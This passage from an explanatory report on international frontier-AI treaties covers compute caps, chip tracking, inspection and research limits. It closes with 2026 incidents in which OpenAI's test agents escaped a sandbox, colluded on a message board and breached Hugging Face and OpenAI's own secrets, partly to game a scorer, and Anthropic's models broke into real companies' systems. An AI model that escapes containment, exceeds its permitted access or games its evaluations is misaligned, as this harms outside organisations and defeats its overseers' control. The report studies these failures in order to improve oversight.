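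He expects the agency to grow in steps. The safety institutes would first test frontier models and build up their network, then governments would agree on safeguards at the AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance and try out inspections of data centres only after that. Since the later summits have had other priorities, this path looks less promising than it did in 2024.

The penalty comes from what Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement. States could import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Each chip would have a unique identifier in a registry, and auditors would check at random that it was still where its owner said it was. Developers within a country would face the same pressure, because any that refused oversight would not be allowed to collect enough chips for a frontier training run.

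Chips suit this purpose because so few companies make them. For each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control, Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. But the threat weakens as a country learns to make its own chips, and China is building a domestic supply chain. The threat would also be awkward to use against the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips that American firms design, but it is hard to imagine Taiwan cutting off the United States.

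In a certified state, the national regulator would check the developer in the example before training and again before release, and the agency might inspect the data centre in between. In an uncertified state, the developer would run into trouble much earlier, because it would need 100,000 advanced chips that its country could not import. Renting them abroad would be risky, since cloud companies would have to report large jobs for foreign customers.

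Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies eventually train frontier models together, so a training run might belong to a joint project instead of a single developer. He acknowledges that the institutions he proposes would make much less sense if frontier training no longer depended on huge, visible concentrations of chips.

### A cap on training and limits on research

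All the designs so far would let the example run go ahead in a member state if the developer met certain conditions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose prohibiting it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers human extinction a likely result of using current methods to build AI much smarter than people. They want to postpone such systems until someone knows how to build them safely, which they think could take decades.

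Their draft would make the United States and China the first members of an Executive Council, which could act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would write the detailed standards, and either country could veto its decisions. The main rules on training are:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may add more than 10^23 FLOP of further training to a model that existed before the agreement.
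- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who must be physically present at the facility.
- Smaller runs need no approval.

The inspectors would check that the training code used only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could exempt some activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, even above the cap. Each member would also have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 were worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a facility it had declared. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

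The most unusual part is a limit on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a cap on compute alone would gradually stop holding back progress. To prevent this, members would have to restrict research on better general training methods, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

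Restrictions like these would end up in American courts. The closest precedent is the "born secret" rule, under which information about nuclear weapons is classified as soon as someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rule violates free speech. An algorithm for training language models has far more peaceful uses than a bomb design, so a ban would be harder to defend.

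Members would gain supervised access to AI chips and some assurance that their rivals were not training anything larger. A member caught cheating could face closer monitoring, the loss of hardware and economic sanctions. As a last resort, the draft would allow other members to sabotage or attack its AI facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think racing ahead is worse. A government that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, rather than the one in ten they suggest many experts estimate, could reasonably decide that the drawbacks outweigh the added safety.

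The example run is 500 times the cap, so a member state would have to stop it. A developer in a country outside the agreement would face no ban at home, but members would refuse to sell it chips and might take stronger measures.

States would have to agree on who makes decisions as well as how strict the limits are. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contains the same training limits but different institutions. A council of 15 states would take most decisions by majority, and smaller monitored training runs would be approved automatically if an agency did not respond within 30 days. Majority voting would give other countries a real say, but the United States and China could both be outvoted, which makes it harder to see either joining.

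Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, and they sketch a path in six stages:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and announce large training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
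4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers use the time to work on safety and prepare society.
6. The world develops superintelligence under the resulting safeguards.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 belongs in the second stage. Advance notice of training runs would go with it, but neither country has announced that part.

### Where to set the limit

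Other proposals for a ban set the threshold much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collected the thresholds from the Scher draft and three other plans published in 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Lower threshold | What applies above the lower threshold | Computing speed prohibited above |
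|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring and approval | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None | – | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence | 10^20 FLOP per second |

The example run would be illegal under the two lower bans and would need a licence under the two higher ones. Under Miotti's speed limit of 10^19 FLOP per second, it would take at least 19 months, even if no chip was ever idle, while under Aguirre's it could finish in two months.

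Nobody has measured where danger begins, so these numbers can reasonably differ by a factor of a thousand. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and choose a low number to be safe. Their cap is below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the cap by mid-2025. Miotti and Aguirre rely on licences between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, so a regulator could refuse a dangerous training run well below the level of their bans.

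The low cap also leaves a margin for better algorithms. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, in a little over six years a developer could build with 10^24 FLOP what takes 10^27 today. A low cap therefore delays developers, but without the research restrictions it would not delay them for the decades that Scher and colleagues want.

A high limit is much easier to enforce. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why they want to monitor anything larger. At the same speed, a cluster would need 16,000 H100s to reach 10^27 FLOP in two years, so inspectors could ignore many smaller sites. The high limit also wouldn't affect ordinary developers. The best case against the Scher cap is that companies have already trained many models above it without catastrophe, so it would forbid a lot of useful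 work. Its defenders can answer only that future models of the same size will be more capable, which is probably true but doesn't establish how much margin is enough.

### Would a state that signs enforce the rules at home?

All of these designs depend to some extent on governments controlling their own developers. *A Narrow Path*, for example, assumes national regulators independent enough to shut down a training run or even dissolve a company. Chinese regulators work under the Communist Party and would struggle to act against a laboratory that senior leaders regarded as a national asset. They might start by overlooking a small omission in one report and, a few years later, be protecting a project that clearly broke the treaty.

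Beijing's orders also pass through local governments, whose officials advance their careers by bringing in growth and investment. A successful AI laboratory provides both, so these officials have a reason to delay an inspection or help with a flattering safety assessment. Similarly, during China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams. Companies could also evade the rules without official help, perhaps by training several parts of a model below the threshold and combining them later.

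China could still keep a treaty. The IAEA inspects civil nuclear sites there, working with Chinese agencies that are also not independent of the Party, and most accounts describe the sector as well regulated. When the leadership cares about something, it can also act faster than most governments. In 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, one of the country's most powerful technology companies, two days before trading was due to begin. The greater danger may be that Beijing's interests change, because China would have less to lose by leaving the treaty if it could make all the chips it needs.

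In the United States, industry has more opportunities to weaken a treaty without anyone breaking it. Ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a treaty that binds private companies usually needs a separate law as well. Congress passed the one for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, more than a year after the convention entered into force. Companies can lobby over the text of such a law, the regulator's budget and the choice of its director. The regulator may then depend on the industry for expertise. The Federal Aviation Administration, for instance, let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

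Washington has better examples to copy. Scher and colleagues point out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. A similar arrangement could be reasonable for the largest data centres. But the federal government also sees its AI companies as an advantage over China, much as officials in Hebei saw their steel mills as an advantage over the next province. A regulator who wanted to stop the leading American developer would have to argue with the White House as well as the company.

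Mutual recognition is the design most vulnerable to these problems, because members accept a captured regulator's reports along with everyone else's. Certification would reveal a regulator with no staff or powers, but probably not one that made a single corrupt exception. Belfield's inspections would give outsiders some evidence of their own. For training, the Scher draft depends least on national regulators, because inspectors from both powers have to approve each monitored run. Its research limits depend more on national enforcement, because each state would have to punish its own scientists for work that might give that state an advantage.

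Existing studies don't settle how well any of this would work. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed enforcement measures from eight proposals, but deliberately left out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Since neither country can promise a regulator free of political or commercial pressure, a treaty would do better to require things that outsiders can check, such as chip registers, records of refused licences and access for inspectors.

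### When should the limits end?

Even a state that intends to comply will want to know how long the restrictions will last. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked for an answer in earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None defines the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled. They mostly set out how a member can leave.

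Finke assumes a cap on training compute that the parties would raise in steps, and asks what should trigger each increase. A fixed date is the easiest trigger to verify, but reaching it wouldn't show that AI had become safer, and developers could spend the wait preparing to rush ahead. Several years without a serious AI accident would be only weak evidence of safety, because the cap itself might have prevented accidents. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident on purpose.

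Progress on safety is the most accurate trigger for raising the cap, if the parties can agree on how to measure it. They could, for example, require a capable model that skilled testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which testers attacked a system for 3,000 hours in total, and none broke it on all ten test cases. After the challenge opened to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty based on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

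Nobody can yet write a good test, so Finke recommends agreeing on a procedure instead. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them within the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

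Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement with no end date. They suggest lifting the limits only after conditions are met, such as a years-long record of solving safety problems. Since changes require consensus, the United States or China could keep the cap in place indefinitely. Anyone who expects superintelligence to be fatal will prefer that arrangement, but a government with doubts would be more likely to sign an agreement that expires unless that government chooses to continue it.

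The two plans also differ on how quickly a state could leave. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. But the example training run also takes about four months, so a state that had kept 100,000 H100s could give notice on 1 January, start training in May and have its model by the end of August. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice and make the departing state give up or disable its large clusters before it left.

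## Could participating states detect a violation?

A state could stay in the agreement and secretly break a training cap instead of giving notice and leaving. The other members could probably find a hidden site with 100,000 chips, the number used in the example run, but they would often miss one with 1,000. How much that matters depends on where they had set the cap.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: keeping declared data centres within the rules, making sure new chips end up in declared data centres, and finding undeclared ones. They expect the search for undeclared data centres to fail first as caps get lower, which would leave inspectors able to monitor only the chips that states choose to declare.

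### Watching declared data centres

The simplest way to check a declared site is to send inspectors, who can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure how much electricity and network traffic the machines use. Training leaves a different pattern from ordinary use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but only on cloud systems whose users were not trying to fool it.

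Inspectors can also check a developer's account of what it trained. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval at random, repeats the training from the saved copy and sees whether the result matches the next saved copy. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole run. If a developer had falsified a tenth of the intervals (an invented figure), an inspector who checked 20 of them would have an 88% chance of checking at least one that was false.

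Both sides have to trust the machine that does the checking, and the developer has secrets to protect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that can confirm a match without revealing the data. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. The method reveals nothing about any data centre the operator has not declared.

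Ansari rated 20 hardware measures by how close they are to use. Governments can already carry out physical inspections, roughly monitor power use, control exports and analyse trade data. Chip registries and software that estimates a chip's location need engineering work but no fundamental research. Chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of what a developer trained, and built-in off-switches still need research, and these are among the measures that a treaty would need most. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop chips that count their own operations, plus another four years before enough of them were in use. If chip companies started in January 2027, enough would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

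No chip can be completely safe from a government that has it in a laboratory. Ansari argues that it doesn't have to be, as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. The IAEA takes the same approach to nuclear material.

Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, are similarly cautious about what is ready. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, they discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that someone can check, and say that the methods vary in maturity. They also want the two countries to develop methods that both can trust, which is sensible because Beijing would have little reason to accept a sealed device that only American engineers had examined.

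Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about declared sites, mainly because inspectors could cut the power as a last resort. This is technically convincing, but a shutdown would also interrupt service to hospitals and companies that use models running in the same building, so governments would be reluctant to order one on suspicion alone. Methods that let permitted work continue would therefore make an agreement easier to accept and enforce.

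### Following new chips

For new chips, inspectors would need to watch only a handful of companies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

Under the system Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors would follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging until someone installed it in a declared data centre. Members would normally refuse transfers to anywhere else and halt production at any factory they could not track. If tracking failed badly, they could stop making new chips altogether. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that this will probably stay true for some years.

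Taiwan, where TSMC is based, complicates the plan because it is not a party to most treaties. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but considers itself bound by its principles and accepts inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

Inspectors could also check where a chip is after delivery. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers narrows the area further. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require this kind of tracking for exported chips. Mondaq's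 *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026 and that the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version.

A chip's location still doesn't show who is using it, since a company can rent computing power from another country. On 16 November 2026, the United States issued a rule that requires overseas data centres to identify their end users if they serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the rule also requires extra licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Before the rule was released, UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, relaying TechCrunch, put the threshold at the capacity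 of about 750 H100s. Customer records can work at that size, but satellite pictures mostly don't. However, the rule is an American export control, and a treaty that included China would need a version that applied to American customers too.

Some of the necessary cooperation already exists. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains and promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). South Korea signed, so the group includes the home countries of all three memory makers. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

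Ansari warns that the advantage may not last. If other countries learn to make advanced chips before the self-metering versions are ready, nobody will be able to require self-metering.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not cover the ones that people already own. Koopmanschap and Barten rely for these on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI chips and data centres. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without tracing them to a company, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

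Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would draw about a gigawatt of power, so a hidden site would almost certainly be much smaller.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for large facilities. It starts with news, permits and company documents, then confirms what it finds by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images. Epoch AI acknowledges in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it may never hear of some obscure sites, particularly those under 100 megawatts.

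A systematic search using satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents. Such a site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container.

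Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites than large ones. One estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for an inspectorate to visit them all. To find a site drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 H100s, the inspectorate would have to search among millions of ordinary businesses.

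Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source analysis. Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every facility in the sample above that size and missed the only four below it. This is good evidence that satellites can find large sites, but weak evidence about the smallest detectable site, because more effort or an intelligence agency's secret methods might find smaller ones.

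The figure also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They describe their treatment of concealment as very uncertain. Their analysis also leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, any of which could stop an inspector before technical limits do. Nor does it cover what members would do once they had found something.

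Whistleblowers may provide better evidence of a violation than images. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using this as a model and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would probably matter more than the money in a country that treated the project as a state secret.

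### How long would a hidden cluster need?

One H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second. Large training runs don't keep every chip fully busy, so suppose that a hidden site with 10,000 H100s averages 40% of its peak speed:

10,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

At that speed, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. Other sizes scale in proportion.

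| Hidden H100s | Would satellites find the site? | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very likely, unless someone conceals it | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month | 290 days |
| 10,000 | Probably, unless someone conceals it | 3 days | 1 month | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 1 month | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years |
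| 100 | No | 290 days | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

The Scher cap of 10^24 FLOP is by far the hardest to enforce. A site just large enough for satellites to detect could exceed it in about three days, and a smaller site that satellites would probably miss could do so in a month. Enforcement would therefore depend on sales records, informants and inspections, which would have to account for nearly every cluster in the world.

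Scher and colleagues plan for this by having members register the largest clusters first. The deadline would be the first day for clusters with 10,000 H100-equivalents, day 10 for those with 1,000 and day 100 for those with 100. Running at full speed, clusters of these sizes would reach the cap in 1.2, 12 and 117 days, so each deadline falls just before a cluster could exceed it. The schedule works only if governments have found most of the large sites before the agreement begins.

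Al Ramiah's cap of 10^25 FLOP gives inspectors ten times as long to detect a violation. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would still need only a month to reach the cap, and one with 1,000 could reach it within a year. At 10^26 FLOP, the American reporting threshold, the larger site would have to stay secret for 290 days, and someone might well reveal it in that time.

A site with 10,000 H100s would need eight years to break the Miotti and Aguirre bans at 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on larger sites. Miotti's separate limit on computing speed, 10^19 FLOP per second, equals the peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, which is almost exactly the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Aguirre's speed limit corresponds to about 100,000 H100s.

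But both plans also require licences at much lower speeds, equal to about 100 H100s for Miotti and 1,000 for Aguirre. An inspectorate would have as much trouble finding unlicensed clusters of that size as it would under the stricter proposals. And since the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, states may have to lower a cap that is easy to check today to a level that is harder to check.

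### Why research is harder to check

The Scher draft would also ban research on better general training methods, which counting chips would do much less to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It found that researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so a lot of banned research could run on chips that are legal to own. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

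Research also has no measure equivalent to FLOP. An inspector can check a training run's FLOP against a limit, but has to read and understand code to decide whether it contains a forbidden idea. A team working on drug discovery, which would remain legal, might come across a better way to train models of every kind.

Three things would make the inspectors' job easier. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so a secret team would need a bigger, more visible cluster to test its ideas. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough to interview. A criminal ban would also deter many researchers and investors. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls this speculative. Even 1% could be a serious problem if it consisted of one well-funded government laboratory.

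Scher lists 28 possible measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. Governments could introduce whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary intelligence work with little preparation. They could also require several employees at each laboratory to sign statements that no banned research was under way, though Scher thinks such statements would not work against a highly competent cheat.

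The Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for international search warrants and surprise inspections. It lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power, so governments may hesitate to use even a strong right of inspection against each other.

At declared laboratories, AI systems could read all the code and report only what looked like banned research, which would protect other secrets. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. Methods for confirming both still need work, as do most methods for checking what chips are doing.

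One of the more promising checks is to review the code for every large run on the clusters that inspectors already monitor. A secret team may discover a better method on a few chips, but it will want many more to train a powerful model with it. If inspectors find a method that nobody has published, they have evidence of banned research somewhere. This would not catch a state that also had a large secret data centre, but it would keep new methods out of the largest known data centres.

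Other measures on the list would be hard to accept in a free country. They include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces that ban personal devices, and polygraph tests, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A chip registry intrudes much less, because it records equipment, not what people write or say.

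Interviews and whistleblowers also become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research. A secret project would then need chips and a copy of a capable model, but few human experts who might reveal it. Monitoring AI raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy, and small ones can run on consumer hardware. Scher therefore considers undeclared data centres the hardest problem for research limits as well.

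## Why do some developers fail to foresee the consequences?

A developer can obey every rule and still cause harm that it did not expect. Merton's sources of unanticipated consequences explain why people fail to foresee the effects of their actions, but a regulator also needs to know whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Sometimes nobody could have known about it. Sometimes a test or a search of existing records would have revealed it, but nobody checked. Sometimes an employee noticed it, but the information never reached the people who could have stopped the work.

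If nobody could have foreseen a consequence, a rule can do little except limit the damage. If nobody looked for it, a rule can require the developer to look. If somebody knew about it, the company needs to have settled in advance whom staff must tell and who must act. Two well-documented incidents from the summer of 2026, at OpenAI and Anthropic, include examples of all three.

### The Collingridge dilemma

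The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

A frontier model is easiest to change before training, when there is nothing to test, and can become impossible to change once the developer has published the weights.

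Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, so he advised decision-makers to prefer options that let them find mistakes early and correct them easily. Testing a model before release follows this advice because it produces information while the developer can still change its plans, but in July 2026 the testing itself caused the harm.

### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full skill. It ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet. They could fetch software only through an internal service called Artifactory. OpenAI expected them to attack practice targets inside the sandbox.

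On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and copied four private code repositories. They also misused an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and an account at another service that OpenAI does not name. On 19 July, agents got into OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

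Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

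Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions online, while METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents were attacking another company partly to get around a safeguard that did not exist. This would have been very hard to predict. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

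OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part in this. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### What people at OpenAI already knew

The first signs had appeared in the spring. On 12 May, an agent in a training run used Artifactory to leave a note asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw activity on the message board and forbidden internet access.

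On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have considered some hacking normal during a hacking test. On 5 July, after the agents had taken Artifactory offline, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed cyber testing on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

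OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point and had not understood why communication between agents mattered. Some of its staff had seen the behaviour almost six weeks earlier, so this was mainly a failure to pass on information.

Other parts of the incident were harder to foresee, such as the flaws in Artifactory, which were previously unknown. But OpenAI could have learned more from its own records. It had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding rather than research. When it searched the training records after the breach, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased as training went on, and that the training process had sometimes rewarded them.

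A more general warning also came from outside. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-written summary of a METR report from May, says that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. This was a reason to ask what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task, though it was far from predicting an attack on another company.

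All these signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since large companies receive many security alerts that turn out not to matter. But OpenAI accepts that some of the signs could have prompted an earlier response.

OpenAI has since restricted network access from its research systems, strengthened the sandboxes, extended its monitoring to training and evaluation, and paused some of its work. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company is also defining which behaviours staff must report upwards and who can stop a run.

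The rule on pausing is probably more important than the additional monitoring. OpenAI says its new system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the June alert came two weeks before the breach and the run still continued.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but it was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied it. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

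In the most serious case, a fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another exercise, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real.

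Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the internet connection. But the earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had checked Anthropic's own files closely enough to notice the evidence in them. In all four test runs that affected the company with the shared name, the model's written reasoning eventually identified the system as real.

Anthropic began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything either. The harm could therefore have been discovered about three months earlier, though OpenAI's disclosure made it easier to find by showing what to search for.

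The company has promised continuous monitoring of its test records, better tools for investigating them and stricter checks on outside suppliers. It considers its incidents, unlike OpenAI's, closer to an operational failure than to one in the models' training, because its models used an open connection and did not break out. The distinction helps engineers decide what to fix, but it makes little difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered.

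Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-deployment testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Three major developers reported similar failures within weeks of each other, so they probably made similar assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges one of these assumptions, that an exercise with only fictional targets can seem low-risk.

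### When one mistaken developer is enough

These breaches affected a limited number of organisations. Some steps, such as publishing the weights of a highly dangerous model, could affect everyone, and other developers could not undo them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this kind of problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the one who most underestimates its harm decides the outcome. This can happen even if everyone means well and nearly everyone judges correctly.

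Suppose that 10 careful developers are each considering a dangerous step, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Each judges correctly with a probability of 0.95, so the chance that at least one takes the step is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%

With 20 developers, it is 1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64, or 64%. The risk rises even though no developer has become less careful.

The calculation assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which is doubtful when they use similar tests and hire from the same universities. If they all relied on one test and made the same judgement, the chance that at least one takes the step would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Suppose instead that a shared test has a 3% chance of giving them all a wrong result, and that separate mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 5%. The chance that at least one of the 10 takes the step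 is then about 21%.

When developers share the same errors, a mistake is therefore less likely but can be worse. In the 3% of cases where the common test fails, all 10 developers take the step, and none has a reason to warn the others.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that actors compare their evidence before deciding, or treat others' restraint as evidence that their own judgment may be mistaken. A developer that is alone in thinking a release safe should ask what evidence its rivals have. However, deferring to others would also hold back a developer that was right when everyone else was too cautious, and delay something useful. That delay is easier to accept for an irreversible step than for an ordinary product launch.

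### Reporting incidents across borders

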